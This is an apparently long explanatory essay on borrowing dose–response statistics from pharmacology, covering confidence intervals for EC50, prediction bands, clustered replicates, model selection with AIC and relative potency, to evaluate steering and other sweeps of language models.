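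None of these methods can make up for missing information. *Improved Machine Learning Predictions of EC50s Using Uncertainty Estimation from Dose–Response Data* (Bellamy, Dickhaut and King, 2025) gives the example of a molecule that produces no response at any tested concentration. Any EC50 well above the highest dose fits such data, so a profile interval correctly has no upper end. Bellamy and colleagues also calculated Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior range of plausible values. Their range stopped at ten times the highest dose tested, so the upper limit for this molecule would come from the prior, not the experiment.

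### Why the EC50 goes on a log scale

In a GraphPad example, the estimated EC50 is 2.4 µM, with a symmetric interval from −0.42 to 5.21 µM. A concentration can't be negative, and cutting the interval off at zero still doesn't show how low the EC50 might be. The profile-likelihood interval runs from 0.85 to 15.3 µM, so the symmetric interval also leaves out most of the plausible high values.

The usual remedy is to estimate log EC50 and convert the limits back at the end. The EC50 then can't be negative, and its limits come from multiplying and dividing the estimate by the same factor. In GraphPad's example, the standard error of log EC50 is 0.2158, and 10 to that power is 1.644. One standard error therefore means multiplying or dividing the EC50 of 2.4 by 1.644, so it would be wrong to write "2.4 ± 1.644".

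| Method | Lower limit (µM) | Upper limit (µM) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, on the EC50 | −0.42 | 5.21 |
| Symmetric, on log EC50 | 0.74 | 7.8 |
| Profile likelihood, on either scale | 0.85 | 15.3 |

The middle row is calculated from GraphPad's standard error and a multiplier of about 2.36, inferred from its other figures. The profile interval is less symmetrical on the log scale than GraphPad suggests when it calls it close to symmetrical. Its limits lie 0.45 below the estimate and 0.80 above it, which correspond to factors of 2.8 and 6.4. Taking logarithms removed the impossible values and most of the asymmetry, but the upper limit of the symmetric interval is still only about half that of the profile interval. GraphPad's advice to use the profile interval routinely is therefore sound even for people who already work in logarithms.

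The two methods agree more closely when the data are better. *Molecular imaging with engineered physiology* (Desai, Slusarczyk and colleagues, 2016) reports an EC50 of 48 picomolar with an interval of 37 to 63, which is a factor of 1.3 in each direction. EC50s should also be averaged on the log scale. If two experiments give EC50s of 1 and 100, the average of the logarithms corresponds to 10, while the plain average of 50.5 mostly reflects the second experiment.

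A log scale doesn't always work for steering strength, because a curve that spans negative and positive strengths may have a midpoint at or below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Profile likelihood and the bootstrap still work in that case, because neither requires the uncertainty to be symmetric on any particular scale.

### Bands around the curve

An interval for the EC50 shows the uncertainty in one number, while a band shows it for the curve's height at every dose. Three kinds of band look alike on a plot.

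| What is drawn | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Interval for a parameter | Which values of the EC50 fit the data? |
| Pointwise band | At one dose, chosen beforehand, what might the true average response be? |
| Simultaneous band | Where might the true curve lie across all doses at once? |
| Prediction band | Where might the next measurement fall? |

A pointwise 95% band contains the true response at any given dose in 95% of experiments, but it contains the entire curve less often. If the errors at ten doses were independent, all ten intervals would be right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The errors along a fitted curve are correlated, so the true figure is higher but still below 95%. A simultaneous band corrects for this by being wider. For a four-parameter curve, Scheffé's method replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 3.08, which makes the band 57% wider. The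 pointwise band is enough for a developer who fixed the operating point in advance, but one who searches the curve for the most favourable dose needs the simultaneous band, because that dose may look best by chance.

A prediction band also includes the noise of a new measurement, so it has some width however well the curve is known. For yes-or-no responses, the band must describe the rate in a batch of a stated size, since a single answer can only be 0 or 1. On the invented steering curve, the true rate at dose 2 is 45%. A new batch of 100 unrelated prompts, answered once each, could give anything from about 35% to 55%, even if the curve were known exactly.

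Many machine learning plots show an error bar at each tested dose instead of a band, and readers tend to join the tips by eye. This gives at best a pointwise band, with no data to support it between doses. In Pinto's near miss, the whole transition lay between two tested doses, so more prompts would have shortened both bars without showing where the response collapsed. A band from a fitted curve covers the gap, but only by assuming the curve's shape, and it does not include uncertainty about that shape.

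Error bars are also least reliable on the plateaus, which make up much of a dose–response curve. The usual standard error for a proportion p from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero if no answer shows the behaviour. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width error bars, and others that extended past 0 or 100%, on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%, which matters a good deal if the behaviour is dangerous.

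Evaluators usually run the same prompts at every dose, which can make a curve look more certain than it is. Wang (2025) makes this point about training curves in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. A training curve plots a model's score on a fixed set of questions as training proceeds. Its wobble comes from chance in the model's answers, which Wang calls "prediction noise", and doesn't show how the score would change with other questions, which Wang calls "data noise". Similarly, a steering curve can be smooth and still move up or down as a whole with different prompts.

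### What counts as a replicate

Biologists distinguish technical from biological replicates. A technical replicate repeats the measurement on the same material, such as a second well filled from the same flask of cells. A biological replicate uses new material, such as another animal or a separately grown culture. Technical replicates show how noisy the measurement is, but biological replicates are needed to test whether the result holds beyond one flask.

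Because replicate wells are correlated, the Assay Guidance Manual has the laboratory take the mean, or preferably the median, of all replicate wells at each concentration and fit the curve to one point per concentration per run. Extra wells make each point less variable but don't add data points. The Manual also uses the term "fitting error" for the standard error from a single fit, to distinguish it from the standard error over repeated determinations of the same compound. In one example, which the Manual classes as a stable assay, the IC50 of a single control compound ranged from 4.4 to 22.6 µM over 18 runs. The fitting error from one run cannot reflect this fivefold range between runs, or the further differences between laboratories.

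A language model evaluation has more levels of replication than a plate of wells:

| What the evaluator repeats | What the spread reflects |
|---|---|
| The answer to one prompt | Chance in the model's choice of words |
| The prompt, reworded or translated | Sensitivity to wording |
| The test, with unrelated prompts | Differences between prompts |
| The training run, with a new random seed | Chance in training |

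The independent unit depends on the claim. If the claim is about how one model responds to a kind of request, the unit is the prompt, and extra answers to the same prompt are technical replicates. If it is about a training method or a poisoning attack, the unit is the trained model. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *error bars* point out that a standard error from a test set does not show whether a method would work if the model were retrained. In 2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that data sampling, random starting values and the choice of training settings each changed benchmark results markedly. Steering adds another source of variation, because the steering vector comes from a sample of texts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different vector.

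The term "random seed" causes confusion because it can mean a sampling seed or a training seed. A new sampling seed changes each answer separately, so its effects largely average out over many questions, whereas a new training seed can shift many answers together. Wang notes that the formula for sampling-seed noise fails for training-seed noise. When Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed, one benchmark gave more statistically significant differences than chance would produce and another gave fewer.

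*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, is a good example of reporting sources of uncertainty separately. It places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with one interval each for the choice of questions, the choice of human participants and the variation between runs. The first two contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and the third contributes less. With all three included, the 95% lower limit for GPT-5 is the 86th percentile.

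### A thousand answers from fifty prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies much of this reasoning to language model evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the standard error has to account for the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were clustered by passage. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

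Survey statisticians summarise the loss with the design effect. If every group has m members, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two members of the same group. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

Suppose an evaluator steers a model at one dose and samples 20 answers to each of 50 prompts. Assume, as in one of Miller's examples, that the prompts' true response rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6, so ρ = (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3. The design effect is 1 + 19/3, or 7.33, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 136 independent ones. If half of the answers show the behaviour, the naive 95% interval is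 50 ± 3.1% and the correct one is 50 ± 8.4%.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.33 | 429 | ±4.7 points |
| 50 | 20 | 7.33 | 136 | ±8.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 34 | 29 | ±18 points |

Every row has 1,000 answers. With 50 prompts, even an unlimited number of answers would be equivalent to only 50/ρ, or 150, independent answers. With greedy decoding, all 20 answers to a prompt are identical, so ρ is 1 and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 50. Reducing the randomness therefore doesn't improve precision. In a true-or-false version of this example, Miller shows that reducing it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

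The correlation also changes along the curve. It is likely to be high near the ED50 if prompts have very different thresholds, because some then respond almost every time and others almost never. An estimate of ρ at one dose may therefore not hold at other doses.

The cluster bootstrap deals with all of this at once. The evaluator draws 50 prompts with replacement, keeps every answer to each drawn prompt at every dose, refits the curve and repeats. The percentiles of the log EC50 estimates give its interval, and the refitted curves give the bands. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases.

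Clustered standard errors are unreliable on very small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from both clustered standard errors and the bootstrap contained the true value too rarely when data were scarce. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters came close to the stated rate. That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed, but its intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones when Bowyer and colleagues changed those distributions. The ±18 points in the last row of the table is based on ten prompts, so it is probably too narrow.

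### Comparing two curves on the same prompts

Testing two models or two steering methods on the same prompts makes the difference between them less uncertain. A hard prompt is usually hard for both, so the difference between their scores varies less from prompt to prompt than either score does. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question, then the standard error of the mean difference. In the paired bootstrap, the evaluator draws prompts with replacement and keeps both models' answers to each one. To compare two dose–response curves, the evaluator refits both to the same drawn prompts and records the difference in log EC50.

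Wang compares two versions of a model that were trained differently from the same checkpoint. One scored higher throughout on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, but an unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish them. A paired bootstrap put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Averaging repeated answers helped in this paired comparison, although it does little for a single curve once each prompt has several answers. Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts, so most of what remains comes from randomness in the answers. Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks, but all of them measured correctness, so it may not hold for refusals or personality traits. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore use more prompts when estimating one curve, but may do better with repeated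 answers when comparing two similar ones.

A sweep usually involves more than two conditions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's estimators to any number of models with a single regression, in which each question or group of questions has its own random effect. In a test of six models on 1,497 shared questions, claims about which model ranked higher held up only with both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, automates the paired and clustered calculations.

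More prompts cannot remove errors that come from the judge model. When *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) included the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions in the uncertainty, the standard errors became two to three times as large. Ordinary 95% intervals also contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) explains that more items do not help when a judge favours one system's style, because the error is the same on every item and only more judges can average it out. The problem was serious when judges gave scores out of five and nearly vanished when they chose the better of two answers, although the answer shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often. In a steering sweep, a judge that dislikes the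 odd style of strongly steered text would distort the whole curve, and an interval based on prompts alone would not show the distortion.

### How often papers report intervals

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that used an AI judge to compare systems. Of these, 46–67% reported some kind of uncertainty, but fewer than a quarter stated whether they had run the evaluation more than once. (Anand gives the sample size as 227 papers in the text but 92 in a table.) The two audits cover different kinds of paper and count different things, so they are not good evidence that reporting has improved.

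An error bar is also of little use if readers don't know what it represents. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that when AI companies show error bars at all, they nearly always show one standard error, which corresponds to roughly 68% confidence rather than 95%. The NeurIPS conference checklist, reproduced in *Rollout Cards* (2026), asks authors to state which source of variability their error bars capture and how they calculated them, and to avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

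Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, doubts that such rules help. He accepts statistical tests for approving drugs but argues that nobody has explained how they improve machine learning papers, and asks why readers should care about the spread over ten runs of the same code. His complaint is fair for error bars that reflect only reruns on a fixed set of questions, but weaker when someone will use the number. Bellamy and colleagues trained models to predict the EC50s of new molecules and gave less weight to EC50s from poor fits. At least one of their weighting methods improved predictions significantly on 31 of 40 data sets. Picking the best of several methods inflates that count, but the quality of the fit clearly provided information that the EC50 alone did not. It would also help a developer choosing a steering strength, who would need more measurements before relying on an EC50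 that could be six times higher.

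## How is one curve shape chosen over another?

An interval or band around a fitted curve is trustworthy only if the curve's formula is roughly right. The 4PL is the usual first choice, but many formulas produce similarly shaped curves, and software will fit any of them. Pharmacologists have several tools for choosing among formulas. R² is the most familiar but the least useful, and none of the tools can prove that a formula is true.

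### Why a high R² proves little

R² compares the curve's errors with those of a flat line at the average response:

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve, and TSS is the same sum for the flat line. A perfect fit scores 1, and a curve no better than the flat line scores 0. But researchers choose doses that take the response from its minimum to its maximum, so almost any rising curve fits much better than the flat line.

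A straight line fitted to the invented steering curve's responses (bottom 0.05, top 0.85, EC50 2, Hill slope 1.5) at the six doses from 0.5 to 16 has an R² of 0.98 on a logarithmic dose axis. But the line has no floor or ceiling, so at dose 64 it predicts that 116% of answers will show the behaviour.

Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, simulated data from an S-shaped curve at six noise levels and fitted nine formulas to 2,000 data sets per level. They used adjusted R², which penalises each extra parameter. At a low noise level, adjusted R² was 0.99998 for the true formula and 0.9996 for a logistic curve in plain dose instead of log dose, but the evidence from the likelihood favoured the true formula by about 16 orders of magnitude. Adjusted R² ranked the true formula first in only 43% of those data sets, compared with 82% for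 AICc, a score explained below. At the highest noise level, the figures were 35% and 49%.

Spiess and Neumeyer want R² removed from papers on nonlinear fits, or at least supplemented. GraphPad still considers it useful for checking repeated experiments. If a laboratory's R² is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, a run with an R² of 0.2 or 0.95 deserves a closer look.

### Patterns in the errors

A residual is the gap between a measured response and the curve. If the formula is right, residuals scatter around zero at every dose. The data lie below the earlier straight line at doses 0.5 and 1, above it at 2, 4 and 8, and below it again at 16. This pattern shows that a straight line is the wrong shape, despite its R² of 0.98. Dinse and Umbach (2018), in *Dose-Response Modeling*, suggest starting with a plot of the residuals, though they warn that strongly curved formulas need a special version of them.

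A lack-of-fit test makes the same check formal. It compares the curve with a model that has no shape at all, just a separate average at each dose. For D doses with n independent replicates each, and a curve with p parameters,

F = [(RSS of curve − RSS of averages)/(D − p)] / [RSS of averages/(D(n − 1))].

The numerator of F measures how far the curve is from the average response at each dose, and the denominator measures the noise between replicates. A large F means noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The test needs more doses than parameters, so four doses are too few to test a 4PL. For yes-or-no responses, a chi-squared test can check the fit instead.

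A curve may pass the test only because there are too few data to show that it fits badly. With 50 unrelated prompts at each of the six doses, the chi-squared statistic for the straight line would average about 6. The 5% cut-off is 9.5, so the line would usually pass even though it is known to be wrong. With 400 prompts per dose, the statistic would average about 23, and the line would nearly always fail. In a very large evaluation, any formula will fail because of misses too small to matter. Dinse and Umbach accept a curve that fits badly at high doses if it fits well at the low doses of interest, provided the researcher reports the misfit and treats the intervals with caution.

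An F test can also compare two curves if they are nested, meaning that fixing some parameters of one produces the other. For example, a 4PL with its Hill slope fixed at 1 is nested in the ordinary 4PL. The curve with more free parameters always fits at least as well, so the test checks whether it improves the fit by more than unnecessary parameters would by chance. A researcher who fixes the slope at 1 for convenience can use the test to check whether the data contradict that choice.

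### A worked comparison with AIC

Many candidate curves are not nested. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, can rank them:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, and p is the number of estimated parameters, including the size of the noise if the fit estimates it. A lower score is better. For small samples, AICc adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of data points. A curve's weight is exp(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the curves, where Δ is each curve's score minus the lowest score.

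The table does this for five of Spiess and Neumeyer's nine formulas, using their average scores on 26-point data sets with noise of about 1% of the response range.

| Formula | Adjusted R² | AICc | Δ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4PL with bottom fixed at 0 (the truth) | 0.9995 | −40.62 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 4PL | 0.9995 | −38.73 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Five-parameter curve | 0.9995 | −36.57 | 4.05 | 0.09 |
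| Logistic in plain dose | 0.9991 | −26.35 | 14.27 | 0.0005 |
| Weibull curve | 0.9978 | −1.55 | 39.07 | 0.000000002 |

For the 4PL, exp(−1.89/2) is 0.39, and dividing by the sum of 1.52 gives 0.26. The 4PL includes the true curve as a special case, so it isn't wrong here, but it ranks lower because it has a parameter that isn't needed to fit the data.

The weights compare only the models in the list. Without the first three rows, the logistic in plain dose would get more than 99.99% of the weight even though it is the wrong formula. A lack-of-fit test is therefore still necessary for the model with the highest weight.

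AICc also penalizes extra parameters heavily when there are few doses. If a laboratory fits the curves to eight averages, one per dose, the five-parameter curve beats the 4PL only if its RSS is about 1,100 times smaller. With 20 doses, an RSS about 19% smaller is enough. Eight doses are therefore enough to estimate a 4PL but hardly enough to show that another shape is better.

With yes-or-no answers, AIC overstates the evidence if the answers are not independent. In the earlier case of 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, the design effect was 7.33. If each dose uses different prompts and one extra parameter lowers −2 ln L by 14, AIC improves by 12. But divided by the design effect, the drop is only about 1.9, which is less than AIC's penalty of 2 for the extra parameter.

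If several curves have substantial weight, a researcher can average their predictions instead of picking one, as toxicologists do when they set a lower limit on a harmful dose. The interval around the averaged prediction includes some of the uncertainty about the curve's shape. The researcher should not average the parameters unless they mean the same thing in every formula. Averaging also can't help if every curve is wrong in the same direction.

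### Shapes the 4PL cannot draw

On a logarithmic axis the 4PL bends equally sharply at both ends. The five-parameter curve drops this restriction by adding an exponent s:

y = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (C/x)^h)^s

Near the floor the response grows in proportion to x^(hs), while near the ceiling the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to x^(−h). C is no longer the EC50 unless s is 1. Setting the fraction to one half gives

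EC50 = C / (2^(1/s) − 1)^(1/h).

With a slope h of 1.5, the EC50 is 0.48 times C if s is 0.5 and 1.8 times C if s is 2. Treating the C reported by the software as the EC50 gives an error of about a factor of two in either case.

A two-phase curve is the sum of two Hill curves with different EC50s. It can describe a drug that acts on two receptors, or a test in which some prompts respond to much weaker steering than others. It shows a visible plateau in the middle only if the two EC50s are far enough apart and the tested doses are placed to capture it.

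Other responses rise and then fall. Krismer, Schöppe and colleagues (2024), in *Study of key residues in MERS-CoV and SARS-CoV-2 main proteases*, tested antiviral drugs with an engineered virus that can multiply, and make cells glow red, only when a drug blocks a particular viral enzyme. The glow increased with dose, then declined at high doses of some drugs. The likely explanation was that the drugs were poisoning the cells, which two separate toxicity tests confirmed. The two drugs with the clearest decline halved cell viability at 35 and 51 micromolar.

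One can model a response that rises and then falls as a rising Hill curve multiplied by a falling one. The fitted top is the maximum effect the drug would have if it did no harm, which no experiment reaches. If the rising curve has an EC50 of 2, the falling one has a midpoint of 32, and both have a slope of 1.5, the response peaks at dose 8, 79% of the way to the top. Steering a model produces the same kind of curve when high strengths make its output incoherent, and coherence checks then take the place of toxicity tests.

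*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise and fall with a different cause. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the user's question, such as body positions when the question was about probability. Occasionally the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again. They tested ten steering strengths, with about 226 responses at each. Restarts were most common at an intermediate strength, where 2.7% of responses contained one and 1.0% contained one that improved the answer. They were less common under weaker steering because there was little to correct, and under stronger steering because the model was too incoherent to correct itself.

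Those peaks amount to about six responses and two responses, respectively. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.2% to 3.2% for 2 out of 226 and 0 to 1.7% for 0 out of 226, so the sweep alone can't establish whether or where successful self-correction peaks. Other experiments support the rise much better. None of 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, while 3.8% of 4,877 responses contained a successful restart when the strength was set separately for each topic. The fall is plausible because very strong steering produces repetitive text, but its position is uncertain. The sweep also applied the same strengths to every topic, and topics differ in sensitivity, so the average curve is probably lower and broader than the curve for a single topic.

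Some curves have no plateau in the tested range, so they have no relative EC50 to report. This happens, for example, when the chance of at least one success keeps rising with repeated attempts.

### Reading a mechanism into the fit

Researchers sometimes use a fitted Hill slope to infer how a treatment works, for example by taking a slope above 1 as a sign that several parts act together. The slope is poor evidence for this even in its original use, which was to describe oxygen binding to haemoglobin. Haemoglobin has four binding sites for oxygen, but its measured slope is about 2.8.

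Mixing prompts with different EC50s also changes the slope. Suppose half of the prompts follow a Hill curve with an EC50 of 1 and the other half follow one with an EC50 of 4, both with a slope of 4 and plateaus at 0 and 1. At doses 1, 2 and 4, the overall response is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A single Hill curve with an EC50 of 2 and a slope of 1.57 passes through all three points, even though every prompt has a slope of 4. At dose 0.5, however, the single curve predicts 0.10 and the mixture gives 0.03. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fitting each prompt, or each group of similar prompts, separately. A judge model can also distort the slope. If it counts an answer as showing a trait only above some cut-off, a gradual change in the answers can look sudden.

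The same caution applies to whole formulas. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose that steering has two effects. It moves activations towards a concept, and it also pushes them away from the region the network learned to handle in training, so later layers read them less reliably. For a steering strength m, they derive

log-odds = (αm + β) × D(m) + b, where D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p).

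The log-odds compare the model's probabilities for two prewritten answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite. D(m) represents the loss of reliability, and m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, under steering and two ways of changing the models' weights. R² was above 0.95 in most cases, which they take as validation of the mechanism.

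The R² values show only that the formula can describe the curves. The formula has nine parameters. At large m, the first term grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2p), so the curve keeps rising if p is below one half, levels off if p equals one half, and turns back if p is larger. A formula that covers all three outcomes will fit most smooth curves. Xu and colleagues did not fit a rival formula for comparison, such as one based on the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived from different assumptions.

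In a harder test, Xu and colleagues used curves fitted to training prompts to predict the responses to test prompts. Many predictions were good. For steering vectors on AxBench, a set of concepts for testing steering, R² was between 0.65 and 0.80. The worst R² was −12, for a weight change to Qwen, where the squared errors totalled 13 times those of a flat line at the test average. When they refitted the formula to the test prompts in that case, R² was 0.99.

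This failure doesn't refute the mechanism, because the test set was small and its prompts may have had a different starting point, which the formula allows for in β. But it shows that an R² of 0.99 after refitting is weak evidence for the mechanism, since the formula fits well even where its earlier parameters were badly wrong. A better test would fit several formulas at some strengths and compare their predictions at the others.

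### Stating the shapes in advance

A researcher who tries many curves after seeing the data can usually find one that gives a convenient answer. *Combining Multiple Comparisons and Modeling Techniques in Dose-Response Studies* (Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson, 2005) introduced a method for preventing this in drug trials, called MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling). Before the trial, the trial team lists several plausible curve shapes and guesses each one's parameters. Afterwards, it tests whether the response changes with dose at all, and only then fits curves to estimate the dose it needs.

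*Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013) explains how each shape becomes a test. If the groups are equally large and equally noisy, the best weights are the responses that the shape predicts, minus their average. This table gives them for a straight line and for an Emax curve (a Hill curve with a slope of 1) with an ED50 of 2:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
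|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emax weights | −0.46 | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Straight-line weights | −0.38 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

For each candidate shape, the researcher multiplies each group's average response by its weight, adds up the products, and divides by the standard error of the sum. The result is near zero if the dose has no effect and large if the data follow the shape. The researcher then compares the largest result with a cut-off that allows for having tried several shapes. If it exceeds the cut-off, the researcher fits the best-supported shape or, as *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) notes is common, averages over all the candidates.

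The European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed the method in its *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014). Fitting a curve requires at least four doses, including placebo. The opinion reports the applicant's rule of thumb, which is to test four to seven active doses over more than a tenfold range and use three to seven candidate shapes. A small set of shapes may omit the real one, but adding too many weakens the test. The EMA also warns that a trial large enough to detect an effect is usually too small to estimate the right dose. The US regulator, FDA (2016), found the method "fit-for-purpose", and neither agency excludes other methods.

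The evidence is stronger for modelling in general than for MCP-Mod in particular. In the simulations that the FDA's reviewers checked, MCP-Mod clearly beat comparing each dose with placebo, but performed about as well as other modelling methods. Its power to detect an effect was 14 percentage points lower when the true shape was not on its list of candidate shapes. The reviewers also cite an analysis of 33 drugs in which an Emax curve was adequate for all but one, so uncertainty about shape may matter little in drug trials. The FDA's *Determination Letter* to Pfizer accepts a method that uses only Emax curves.

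Steering research has no such record to rely on, so it is worth copying the practice of listing candidate shapes beforehand, including at least one that rises and then falls. The test for whether there is any effect matters less, because the effect of steering on behaviour is often obvious. That test would be more useful in data poisoning, where each dose requires a training run. The three poison counts that Souly and colleagues used, plus a cleanly trained model as the zero dose, would just meet the minimum of four doses.

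### What scaling laws have taught

Machine learning's longest experience of curve fitting comes from scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a lower limit that the loss approaches but no experiment reaches. Developers use the fitted values to decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data.

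In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the Chinchilla paper's plots and refitted the formula. Their values were noticeably different and agreed better with the results of the Chinchilla team's two other methods. The original confidence intervals were narrow enough to require more than 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The Chinchilla team later said that its fitting program had stopped too early. A pharmacologist would consider this an ordinary failure to converge, but here it affected advice on how to spend very large training budgets.

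A fitting program can also converge and still return arbitrary parameter values. Suppose every training run uses 20 tokens per parameter, and α equals β. The last two terms then combine into (A + B/20^α)/N^α, so any A and B with the same combined value fit equally well. The curve predicts the loss correctly for models trained at that ratio but cannot be relied on at any other. Real experiments vary the ratio, which reduces the problem but does not always remove it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the choice of optimiser (the search procedure) determines which one the researcher gets. The same problem arises in dose–response modelling when the data stop before the curve's plateau.

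The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarises an analysis of these choices, which found that different optimisers can reach notably different answers from similar starting values, that the starting values can change the result dramatically, and that the measure of error matters when the data contain outliers. Readers often can't check these choices, because over half of the scaling-law papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) gave little or no information about how they fitted their curves. An easy safeguard when fitting a steering curve is to run the fit from many different starting values and report whether the answers agree.

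### When no formula is needed

Drug trials test few doses because each dose requires patients, but testing another steering strength only requires generating more text. Thirty-eight strengths, each 10% above the last, cover the range from 0.5 to 16. Running 200 prompts at each strength produces 7,600 answers, from which an evaluator can see roughly where the response crosses 50% without assuming a formula for the curve.

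Some smoothing is still useful because, on the invented curve, the response near the EC50 changes by about 3 percentage points per step, less than one standard error with 200 unrelated prompts. A monotone fit pools data from neighbouring doses, assuming only that the response never falls as the dose rises. If four successive responses are 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60, it replaces each of the middle two with their average, 0.275, and leaves the others unchanged. Dinse and Umbach also describe monotone splines, which join short polynomial pieces into a smooth rising curve. Either fit can give an ED50, and a bootstrap over prompts can give its interval.

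The assumption that the response never falls as the dose rises needs checking first. In Pinto's OLMo 2 7B experiment, refusals fell from nearly all answers to almost none when the model broke down. With equal numbers of prompts at each dose, a monotone fit to the doses on either side of that collapse would estimate about 50% at both. A smooth curve that can turn down would avoid this error.

Flexible fits also give little guidance outside the tested doses, where a formula gives a definite but possibly wrong prediction. They therefore work best for steering and other treatments that are easy to test at many doses. The choice of formula still matters when every dose requires a new training run, or when the dose of interest is beyond the range researchers can test.

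## Can two treatments be compared by one number?

Pharmacologists often say that one treatment is, for example, twice as strong as another, but they first check that the two fitted curves have the same shape. If the shapes differ, the answer depends on the dose or the size of effect at which they compare the treatments.

### Potency and efficacy

A more potent drug reaches half of its own maximum effect at a lower dose, while a more efficacious drug has a higher maximum. Neither property implies the other. Some drugs, called partial agonists, can occupy every receptor in a tissue without fully activating them. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* gives the example of pilocarpine, which acts on the same receptors as acetylcholine but activates them less. According to *The affinity–efficacy problem*, R. P. Stephenson proposed efficacy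 in 1956 as a property separate from how tightly a drug binds, which allowed one theory to explain full agonists, partial agonists and blockers.

Suppose treatment A has an EC50 of 1 and a top of 40%, and treatment B has an EC50 of 15 and a top of 90%. Both have a bottom of 0 and a Hill slope of 1.

| Dose | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 36% | 36% |
| 100 | 40% | 78% |

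A is more potent and B is more efficacious. An experimenter who tested only one dose could conclude that A is stronger, that B is stronger, or that they are equal, depending on the dose.

The ratio of the EC50s, which is 15, is no better. Each EC50 is the dose that produces half of that treatment's own maximum response, so the ratio compares the dose at which A produces a 20% response with the dose at which B produces a 45% response. For the same response, the dose of B is never 15 times the dose of A. It is 5.6 times as large for a 10% response and 2.5 times as large for a 30% response, and no dose of A produces a 50% response.

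### When one curve is the other shifted

Relative potency is the ratio of the doses of two treatments that produce the same response. It is a single number only if that ratio is the same at every response level. For Hill curves, *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy reveals Hand model* gives the condition as equal maximum effects and equal Hill slopes. On a logarithmic dose axis, one curve is then the other shifted sideways, so pharmacologists call the curves parallel. The paper describes this case as central but rare.

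The formula for EC_F shows what happens when only the slopes differ. If both curves run from 0 to 1, the ratio of the doses needed for a fraction F of the effect is

dose of B / dose of A = (EC50 of B / EC50 of A) × (F/(1 − F))^(1/h_B − 1/h_A).

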